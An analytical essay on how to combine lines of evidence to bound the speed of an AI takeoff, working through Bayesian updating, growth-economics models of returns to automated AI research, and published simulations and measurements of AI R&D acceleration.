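# Combining independent lines of evidence to bound the speed of AI takeoff

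## What takeoff speed is and why one kind of evidence cannot settle it

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities rise once AI systems do a large share of AI research. Estimates range from days to decades, and people who look at the same data still disagree. Climate scientists had a similar dispute over climate sensitivity, which is the eventual global warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. They narrowed their disagreement by combining several kinds of evidence in one calculation. The same method might work for takeoff speed, but it first requires choosing among several definitions of the term.

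### The research feedback loop

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, set out the basic idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, from History of Information, traces the later idea of a singularity to this passage. Good's argument gives a reason to expect each machine to have a better successor, but no reason to expect that successor within a day rather than thirty years.

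The loop can start long before any machine surpasses every human. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Leading AI companies were already using their best models to help build the next ones, mostly for engineering, such as writing and debugging code, and less for scientific work, such as choosing hypotheses and designing experiments. AI's share of the work has grown since. Anthropic reported that by August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. That figure comes from *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 GovAI white paper co-written by senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

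AI progress has four main inputs: computing power (compute), algorithms, data and research labor. Compute is the stock of chips used to train models, run them and carry out experiments. Algorithms are the methods for designing, training and using models. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which is the performance a model can reach with a given amount of computation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses an estimate that, in early 2025, the computation needed for a fixed level of performance was falling roughly threefold a year. Data is the text, code and practice problems that models learn from. Research labor is the work of finding better algorithms and producing much of the data.

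Automation changes research labor most. A company can run many copies of a trained model at once, so the size of its research staff no longer depends on how many people it can hire. GovAI estimates that today's frontier workforce numbers in the thousands and that AI could add the equivalent of millions. But the copies and the experiments they propose both run on chips, so a company that used all its compute to run copies would have none left for experiments. Much of the dispute over takeoff speed is about how far abundant labor can make up for scarce compute.

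Forethought, a research group, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or expands chip production. Waiting for factories slows both chip loops but not the software loop, so the fastest scenarios usually involve a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by better software on fixed hardware. Whether the acceleration would sustain itself depends on the returns to software research, which are roughly how much extra efficiency each increase in research effort produces.

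### What counts as fast

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds human performance in almost every domain. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) summarize his categories in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

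The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth instead. On his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades, so even his slow takeoff would be unprecedented. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so someone would build it first, and it would already transform the world. Years later he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of sudden takeoff. Sarma and colleagues also describe a more skeptical position, that shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight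 could put a decade or more between AI that fully automates research and superintelligent AI.

Authors define these terms differently. A textbook from CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, describes slow takeoff as gradual improvement over months or years, which Bostrom would class as moderate. Speed also differs from continuity, since a takeoff could pass through every intermediate level of ability and still be over in a few months. Another way to measure speed is to compare rates of progress instead of timing the takeoff from start to finish. The acceleration factor is the current pace of AI progress divided by its pace in a stated earlier period, so a year's progress in five weeks would be a factor of about ten. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that GovAI's coauthors consider a scenario of about that size, with a year of advances in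 a matter of weeks. They also name factors that could prevent it, including limited compute, diminishing returns and the time that training runs take.

Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, the dates at which AI reaches some milestone. Human-level AI might arrive in 2029 and then improve slowly for decades, or arrive in 2060 and improve rapidly within a month. Takeoff speed is also separate from diffusion, the spread of a capability through the economy. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. AI may spread faster because it is software, but capabilities could still climb rapidly inside a few companies while economic statistics barely moved. Such a takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's measure but might not be by Christiano's, so any estimate of takeoff speed has to state its measure.

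The speed of takeoff matters because it determines how much time people have to react, and institutions do not speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In a fast AI takeoff, governments and companies would have little chance to learn from mistakes with one generation of models before the next arrived, and the public might learn of a capability long after a company had it. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. In their statement, which Clark reprinted in *Import AI 467*, they admit that "it is hard to predict exactly how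 much this will accelerate AI progress". Preparing for a faster takeoff than the one that happens also has risks. IFP, an American policy institute, warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures for disease.

### Why more of the same data may not help

Participants in the Georgetown workshop tended to fall into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other an early plateau. Toner and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different pictures of how research works:

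- AI takes over a growing fraction of the work, productivity rises tenfold and then a hundredfold, and faster research soon clears each bottleneck.
- Automation keeps rising, but the extra research yields too little to drive further gains, and capabilities level off.
- Some tasks resist automation and set the pace for everything else. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% still took as long as before, research would go ten times faster and no more.
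- Humans keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and that AI cannot yet do.

All four pictures allow for a steep increase in automation at this stage, so Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% does little to distinguish between them. Failures are just as ambiguous. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, a skeptic could blame a lack of general intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools that somebody would soon fix.

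Measuring the pace of progress directly seems more promising, but the available measurements conflict. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarking showed its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that the results differ because Anthropic's index contains more coding and other tasks that a model carries out as an agent, while progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch's. Even if the two indices agreed, they would not show what caused the trend. Heavier spending on chips can speed up progress without any feedback loop, and if each further gain takes more work than the last, full automation of research might only keep the existing trend going.

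Other kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. Mathematical models of the research process describe the feedback loop exactly, but they depend on parameters that nobody has measured well. Trend lines start from measurements but assume that the trend will continue. Experts know the work firsthand but have no track record of predicting a takeoff. The argument for combining these kinds of evidence is that their weaknesses differ, so an error in one won't necessarily recur in another.

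### Prior, likelihood and conditional independence

The rules for combining evidence come from probability theory and rely on three ideas. The first is the prior, the probability that a person gives to a hypothesis before using the evidence in question. If the prior is exactly zero, no evidence can raise the probability. Gizmodo reports that Good, who worked in this tradition, gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new data.

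The likelihood is how probable the observed evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose that takeoff can only be fast (F) or slow (S), and that a report (E) finds that AI progress sped up last year. Suppose also that such a report would appear with a probability of 60% if takeoff were going to be fast and 20% if it were going to be slow, since other things can cause a speedup. The report then favors fast over slow by 3 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

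$$\frac{P(F \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid F)}{P(E \mid S)}$$

Someone who began at even odds moves to 3 to 1, a 75% probability of fast takeoff. The update depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, so a rising share of automated research can be striking and still be weak evidence about speed. If it is almost as probable before a slow takeoff as before a fast one, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly move. The two camps at the workshop may also disagree about the likelihoods, and then the same observation moves their odds by different amounts.

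Now a second report arrives that, taken alone, also favors fast takeoff by 3 to 1. If it is independent of the first, the ratios multiply to 9 to 1, or 90%. If its writers merely repeated the first report, the odds stay at 3 to 1, because a repetition was equally probable whether takeoff was going to be fast or slow. Both cases follow from one formula:

$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid F) = P(E_1 \mid F) \times P(E_2 \mid E_1, F)$$

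The last term is the probability of the second report given the first. We can replace it with the plain likelihood $P(E_2 \mid F)$ only if the two reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true value is fixed, knowing the error in one line of evidence doesn't help predict the error in the other. The independence must be conditional because good lines of evidence should agree. Two accurate thermometers give similar readings because both respond to the temperature. But if both hang in the same sunny window, both will read too high, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

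Partial overlap between reports weakens the combined evidence more than one might expect. Suppose the second report is equally likely to copy the first or to be fresh work. Given the first report, the probability of the second is 80% if takeoff will be fast (half of 100% plus half of 60%) and 60% if it will be slow. Its ratio falls from 3 to 4/3, and the combined odds are 4 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The result also depends on the prior. A person who began with a 10% probability of fast takeoff would reach 50% after two independent reports, but only 25% if the second was a copy.

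Real takeoff speeds fall along a range, so the prior becomes a distribution over possible values $v$, and each line of evidence contributes a curve $L_i(v)$ that gives its likelihood at each value. If the lines are conditionally independent, the curves multiply:

$$p(v \mid E_1, \ldots, E_n) \propto p(v) \times L_1(v) \times \cdots \times L_n(v)$$

AI forecasters often assume that their lines of evidence are independent without testing it. Sarma and colleagues call expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models independent methods, so they treat the shared shift toward earlier dates for human-level AI as a stronger signal. Yet they also note that prediction markets often move quickly after major model releases, and surveyed experts see those releases too. If the releases looked more impressive than they were, both methods would err in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues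 are more careful about AI companies' forecasts and investments, which they say can reinforce each other without being independent confirmation. Their examples concern timelines, but evidence about takeoff speed can overlap in the same ways.

Climate scientists used this kind of calculation to narrow the range for climate sensitivity. Takeoff speed is harder to bound, because no takeoff has happened yet and people keep changing AI research while they study it. Anyone who tries also has to work out which lines of AI evidence are independent enough for their likelihoods to be multiplied.

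## Which quantity could be bounded

Bayes' rule lets us multiply likelihoods only if each one is a function of the same quantity. In climate science that quantity is climate sensitivity. A specialist in clouds and a specialist in ice ages can both ask how probable their observations would be if doubled carbon dioxide warmed the planet by 3°C. AI researchers have not agreed on a similar quantity. They publish results about at least four, and converting one into another requires extra assumptions.

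| Candidate target | What it leaves out | Evidence that bears on it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time between two milestones | The path in between, and whether software or chips drove it | Expert forecasts, simulations |
| Peak acceleration factor | How long the peak lasts | Measurements of recent progress, uplift studies |
| Years of past progress made in one year | Bursts within the year, and which abilities improved | Capability trends, measurements of pace, simulations |
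| Returns to software research (r) | The starting speed, and growth in computing hardware | Records of research effort and algorithmic efficiency |

### Time, pace and distance

Calendar time is the most direct measure of how long people have to react. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a simulation that estimates the time between two milestones. The first is an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. The second is a superintelligence whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, the simulation gave a 26% chance that the gap would be less than one year and a 43% chance that it would be less than three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% by judgment, partly because the simulation omits the automation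 of chip design and production.

Nobody has built an AI that reaches either milestone, so estimating the interval between them from present-day data requires a model. The modelers call their own translation from research ability to general ability "very rough". The interval would also be a whole stage shorter if it started at an AI that matches the best human researchers instead of one that only codes.

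The acceleration factor has the advantage of being measurable now. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of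 a speedup on three of four metrics.

Anthropic's safety policy already uses this quantity, with a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). But measurement may get worse as the factor rises. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. And the peak pace doesn't show how long it lasted. A thirtyfold pace for one week would produce about seven months of progress, while a fivefold pace for a year would produce five years.

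Measuring progress over a full year accounts for how long the acceleration lasts. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what happens once AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times faster. They put the probability that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year at about 60%, and the probability of at least ten years at about 20%. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated that from OpenAI's o3 model. Their measure, the average acceleration factor over the year, hides shorter bursts. They also put the chance of three years' progress in four months at about 40%.

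Counting in years also avoids part of a problem with scales. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, but the Elo scale is logarithmic, so their odds of winning have grown roughly exponentially. Whether progress "accelerates" can therefore depend on the units. The time the old trend would have taken to reach a given level is the same on any scale that ranks the systems in the same order. But beyond the levels already reached, one has to extrapolate the old trend, and the answer again depends on the scale because a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another.

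### Deriving the returns to software research

The fourth candidate, r, comes from growth economics. Many models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995) argued that the record of industrialized countries contradicted this, and proposed a model in which long-run growth depends on population growth. For AI, its central equation describes how software efficiency $A$ changes over time:

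$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\dot{A}$ is the rate of improvement, $L$ is research labor and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is usually at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other. The exponent $\beta$ is positive because the easiest improvements come first. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

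When software efficiency doubles, the factor $A^{-\beta}$ cuts the growth rate by a factor of $2^{\beta}$. To restore the growth rate, $L^{\lambda}$ must rise by the same factor, so labor must double $\beta/\lambda$ times. In Jones's model, the extra labor has to come from population growth.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware $C$. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so $L = CA$. Each doubling of efficiency then supplies one doubling of labor, while keeping up the pace takes $\beta/\lambda$ doublings. Progress accelerates if the supply exceeds the requirement, which happens when

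$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, framed the dispute as a contest between the feedback loop and diminishing returns. People can also check the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ against history. During steady growth, $A^{\beta}$ has to rise as fast as $L^{\lambda}$, so efficiency doubles $\lambda/\beta$ times whenever cumulative research input doubles. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the level of technology has no natural units, so data can determine such ratios but not the separate exponents.

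To get from r to speed, put $L = CA$ into the growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling now takes $q = 2^{\beta-\lambda} = 2^{\beta(1-r)}$ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes time $D$, ten doublings (a roughly thousandfold gain) take $D(1 + q + q^2 + \cdots + q^9)$. The table gives the totals as multiples of $D$.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last (β = 1) | Time for ten doublings (β = 1) | Time for ten doublings (p = 0.3) |
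|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 6.5 |

Setting $\beta = 1$ keeps the arithmetic simple but may exaggerate the differences. It also means that $r$ can exceed 1 only if $\lambda$ does, in which case two researchers together would achieve more than twice as much as one. The last column uses a version from Davidson and Houlden, who let research depend on both labor and a fixed supply of computing for experiments. They write $p$ for the number of times the pace of progress doubles when labor doubles overnight, and $r = p/\beta$. Each doubling then takes $2^{p(1/r-1)}$ times as long as the last. The threshold for $r$ is still 1, but at their median $p$ of 0.3, raising $r$ from 0.8 to 2 cuts the total time by half instead of by nine-tenths.

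So r alone does not determine how fast a takeoff would be. The length of the first doubling matters as much. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation would immediately speed this up by a factor between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. With $\beta = 1$ again, ten doublings take almost nine months if r is 1.2 and the initial speedup is 2. They take seven and a half months if r is 0.8 and the speedup is 8, even though each doubling then takes longer than the last.

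### Why small errors near 1 matter

Values of 0.8 and 1.2 for r lie well inside current uncertainty, since Tadepalli's 95% interval for the efficiency form of r runs from 0.45 to 2.52. With $\beta = 1$, ten doublings take about three and a half times as long at r = 0.8 as at r = 1.2. Twenty doublings take 101 times as long as the first doubling at r = 0.8 and 7 times as long at r = 1.2, so the same error in r produces a fourteenfold difference.

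Climate scientists know this kind of sensitivity well. Warming melts ice and adds water vapor to the air, which causes more warming. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, wrote the total as

$$\Delta T = \frac{\Delta T_0}{1-f}$$

where $\Delta T_0$, about 1.2°C, is the warming without feedbacks and $f$ is their combined strength. If $f$ is 0.65, the planet warms by 3.4°C. An error of 0.13 downward gives 2.5°C, and the same error upward gives 5.5°C. Symmetric uncertainty about the feedbacks becomes a long upper tail for the temperature, and the tail grows as $f$ approaches 1.

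The research equation gives the same formula when r is below 1. If a company doubles its hardware, AI labor doubles once directly. The added labor does more research, which eventually produces r extra doublings of software efficiency. Those add r doublings of labor, which lead to $r^2$ more, and so on, for a total of $1/(1-r)$ doublings. One doubling of hardware therefore eventually produces two doublings of AI labor at r = 0.5, five at 0.8 and ten at 0.9. More chips can greatly increase AI labor when r is just below 1, even though the system cannot sustain an acceleration on its own.

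Roe and Baker treat values of $f$ at or above 1 as an unphysical runaway, but nothing comparable rules out an $r$ above 1. They also concluded that better measurements of the feedbacks would shrink the tail of the climate sensitivity distribution only slightly. *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable* (Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau, 2009) started from the same assumptions and concluded the opposite.

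Roe and Baker show that a Bayesian would get their skewed curve from a uniform prior over the feedbacks. A uniform prior over r would likewise be far from uniform over speeds, so anyone who wants to bound speed should state the prior in terms of speed.

### Growth without a vertical asymptote

With r = 2 and $\beta = 1$, any number of doublings, not just ten, can fit into twice the time the first doubling takes. The curve has a vertical asymptote, a date by which efficiency passes every finite level. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how much this result depends on the form of the equation. Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent in $\dot{A} = kA^r$, which equals $1 + \lambda - \beta$ in Jones's notation. The threshold is 1 for both versions of r, and the two are equal when $\beta = 1$. Otherwise they differ. The median values in Davidson and Houlden give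 an r of 1.2 in the sense of returns to research, and 1.05 in Ord's.

Ord replaces the power of $A$ with any positive function $f(A)$, which is unrelated to the climate feedback. Each small gain $dA$ takes a time $dA/f(A)$, so the time needed to grow without limit from a starting level $A_0$ is

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

An asymptote exists only if this integral is finite, a requirement Ord calls the blow-up condition. If $f(A) = A\log A$, growth is faster than any exponential, but the integral is infinite, so there is no asymptote. This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution were proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. In smooth equations, such cases fall in a narrow range between exponential growth and blow-up. Ord thinks they become the normal outcome once one accounts for the time each pass through the loop takes.

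He calls that time the generation time. An AI has to find an improvement, and somebody or something has to build it into a successor before the successor can look for the next one. In an old model by Ray Solomonoff, each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next, so the loops take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. Ord proves that an asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total while capability grows without bound. If no loop can be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many can happen before any date, and there is no asymptote however much each loop contributes.

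A floor of this kind seems very likely. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but better pretraining takes months and a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. With r = 2 and Davidson and Houlden's median starting speed, the first doubling takes about 11 days and the tenth about half an hour, far less than any company needs to train a frontier model. If each doubling required one loop and no loop could take less than a week, ten doublings would take 74 days instead of 23.

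A floor on generation times doesn't make takeoff slow. Ord expects growth to speed up while generation times fall, then continue at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off. Even a constant tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress each year. Whether the curve has an asymptote therefore matters less for preparation than how far capabilities rise before generation times stop falling.

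### Is r constant enough?

A target has to stay roughly constant while different people measure it in different ways. Roe and Baker also assumed that feedback strength stays the same as the planet warms, and climate sensitivity would still be a usable target if feedback strength changed modestly. But they were studying a few degrees of warming. A software takeoff might increase efficiency a thousandfold or much more, and r could change a great deal over that range.

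Davidson and Houlden assume in their simulation that r falls by an equal step with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit of what software can achieve. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after one-sixth of the distance to that limit, or about seven of the 44 doublings in their median estimate. Progress has stopped accelerating by then, although it may still be very fast. The result therefore depends heavily on the distance to the limit, which they estimated largely by guesswork at 6 to 16 factors of ten. In the online comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them accepted that the range should be much wider.

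The value of r also depends on what counts as a doubling. One of Davidson and Houlden's intermediate estimates doubled when they counted better capabilities as well as more efficient operation. Tadepalli splits the returns in two and requires both to exceed 1, so a single r may not be the right condition. Ord shows that, unless the form of the equation is known, returns above 1 over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, though he still counts them as some evidence for one. It therefore seems better to use r as an important input to the calculation than to bound r itself.

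### A working target

The best quantity to bound is the number of years of past progress made in one year. We can define $v$ as the number of years' worth of AI progress that the world's leading AI developer makes in its fastest twelve months after AI becomes able to do all of the developer's AI research. A year's worth is measured at the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If $v$ is 1, automation has only maintained the earlier pace. The definition remains usable whether growth is exponential, faster than exponential or slowing down.

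All the evidence in the table can inform $v$, though some of it only through a model. Measured acceleration factors are in the same units as $v$, but they describe a time when humans still do part of the research, so using them requires assumptions about what further automation adds. Estimates of $r$ have to be combined in a simulation with the initial speedup, $p$ and the distance to the limits of software. Forecasts in calendar time need a conversion from milestones to years of progress. Davidson and Houlden attempted one for AI 2027, an earlier scenario by some of the AI Futures modelers. They judged that its median forecast packed about ten years of progress into 13 months, which put it near the fastest fifth of their simulations. The conversion depends on a guess about how much computing separates a typical expert from a top one, so the likelihood should account for errors in it.

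Published numbers need two corrections before they can be compared. First, Davidson and Houlden hold computing hardware fixed, while $v$ counts progress from every source. They attribute half of recent progress to growth in computing, so if that growth continued at its old rate, it would add about half a year of progress each year. Second, they measure progress against the pace of 2020 to 2024. Epoch AI found that progress later sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Three years of progress at the older pace therefore probably equal fewer than three at the pace of 2024 and 2025.

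It makes sense to calculate with the logarithm of $v$ because most of the uncertainties multiply. For example, a starting speed that is wrong by a factor of two makes the whole simulated takeoff wrong by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 to 3 is about as large as the step from 3 to 10. Results for $v$ should also include a figure for the fastest four months, since three years of progress spread over a year would leave more time to react than the same progress in four months.

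## What models of the research process imply

Climate scientists estimate climate sensitivity partly from physics, by working out how much each process, such as cloud formation, amplifies or dampens warming. The closest equivalent for AI is to model how research produces better AI and what could slow progress once AI does the research. The equation behind r already accounts for one such factor, the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Modelers have proposed others, including duplicated effort, tasks that AI cannot yet do, scarce computing power for experiments, and the time it takes to train models.

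The exponent $\lambda$ in that equation accounts for duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling the speed of research takes four times as many researchers, and a million AI researchers achieve only a thousand times as much as one. Historical returns to research reflect the duplication among human researchers, so they would overestimate the returns to AI research if copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, and underestimate them if copies coordinate better than people do.

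### The elasticity of substitution

A missing skill or a shortage of chips does less damage when other inputs can make up for it more easily. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing company changes the ratio between two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, writing code and choosing experiments. AI makes a team a hundred times as productive at writing code ($x = 100$), while people choose experiments at the old pace ($y = 1$). The usual formula for research output is

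$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + \tfrac{1}{2}y^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

| σ | Research output when coding is 100 times as productive | Research output when coding is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and the slow one sets a ceiling on research. When it is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough code can make up for a shortage of good experiments. Programmers can also switch to choosing experiments. If they all do, $y$ doubles, and the ceiling at $\sigma = 0.61$ rises from 3.0 to 5.9.

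### Capability and efficiency

In the simplest models, enough mediocre researchers can replace any great one. Tadepalli considers this implausible, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into many complementary tasks, and divides AI progress into gains in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and gains in efficiency, the research output that AI gets from a unit of computing on those tasks. Getting better at a task that AI could already do counts as a gain in efficiency, because Tadepalli treats doing a task better as equivalent to doing it using less computing.

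The company in the model has a fixed staff $L$ and a fixed stock of chips for running AI researchers, who do the work of $X$ people. It divides both among the tasks to get the most research done. If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, total research effort $R^*$ cannot exceed either of two limits:

$$R^* \le L + X \qquad \text{and} \qquad R^* \le \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

The expression on the left is the total supply of labor, and the one on the right is the maximum research effort with unlimited AI labor, given the tasks that only people can do. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, this maximum is ten times the original research effort if $\sigma$ is 0, which is Amdahl's law again, and about 370 times if $\sigma$ is 0.61. But if the chips supply only three times as much labor as the staff, research effort can rise at most fourfold in either case.

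An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI labor becomes abundant, but research is held up by the tasks that only people can do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total supply of labor stays the same. Meanwhile, ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. An explosion doesn't require full automation in this model. The share of tasks left to people never reaches zero, but it has to shrink fast enough.

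Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return to research that must exceed 1:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

Efficiency returns, $r_E$, are r applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns, $r_C$, are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The smaller of the two determines growth in the long run.

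Efficiency growth $g_\nu$ and research labor growth $g_R$ come from existing estimates. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses the time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI completes with 50% probability. It grows at rate $g_h$, and software accounts for a share $s$ of that growth. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The tail index $k$ describes how quickly the amount of work falls as task length increases. With $k = 1.31$, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. That value is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. When Tadepalli includes tasks down to one hour, $k$ falls to 0.52, and each doubling automates about 30%.

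| Input | Central value | Range | Share of the uncertainty it explains alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency, $g_\nu$ | 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research labor, $g_R$ | 0.86 (2.4-fold a year) | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Growth of time horizon, $g_h$ | 1.93 (6.9-fold a year) | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |
| Software's share of that growth, $s$ | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Tail index, $k$ | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
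| Elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |

The growth rates are in natural logarithms per year. The central values give efficiency returns of 1.07 and capability returns of 3.45, so both conditions hold, the efficiency condition only barely. Tadepalli also drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

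The 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of one. The share depends on the ranges sampled, which were chosen to span the published evidence. The median capability return across the draws is 2.01, well below the central estimate of 3.45, mostly because the ranges for $k$ and $\sigma$ extend further below their central values than above them.

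The more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it gives the lower return in 80% of draws. No explosion occurs in the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth produce one. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining uncertainty depends on how efficiency growth combines with the other inputs, especially the growth of research labor. The elasticity matters surprisingly little. Even at $\sigma = 0$, where no task can make up for another, capability returns are about 1.35 when the other inputs are at their central values.

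When returns are this close to 1, whether an explosion occurs is also a poor guide to speed. With $\beta = 1$, ten doublings of efficiency take 8.1 times as long as the first doubling if returns are 1.07, and 10.3 times as long if they are 0.99. The 0.99 figure is the median of the lower return across the draws.

The model also omits two important uses of chips, training new models and running experiments, and counts only the computing that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli calls experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The 49% therefore applies only if AI researchers never have to wait for chips to run experiments. The model also leaves out full automation and any special effect of superhuman judgment about which research to pursue, which could shift the result in the opposite direction.

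### Computing power for experiments

Davidson and Houlden do account for experiments in their model, through an exponent $p$ that covers both duplicated effort and limited computing. Thirty copies of each researcher, working at 30 times human speed, multiply labor by 900. At the median $p$ of 0.3, this speeds up research by a factor of $900^{0.3}$, or 7.7. This initial speedup can produce years of progress before diminishing returns erode it, which helps explain why most of their simulated takeoffs fit three years of progress into one, even though many start with an r below 1.

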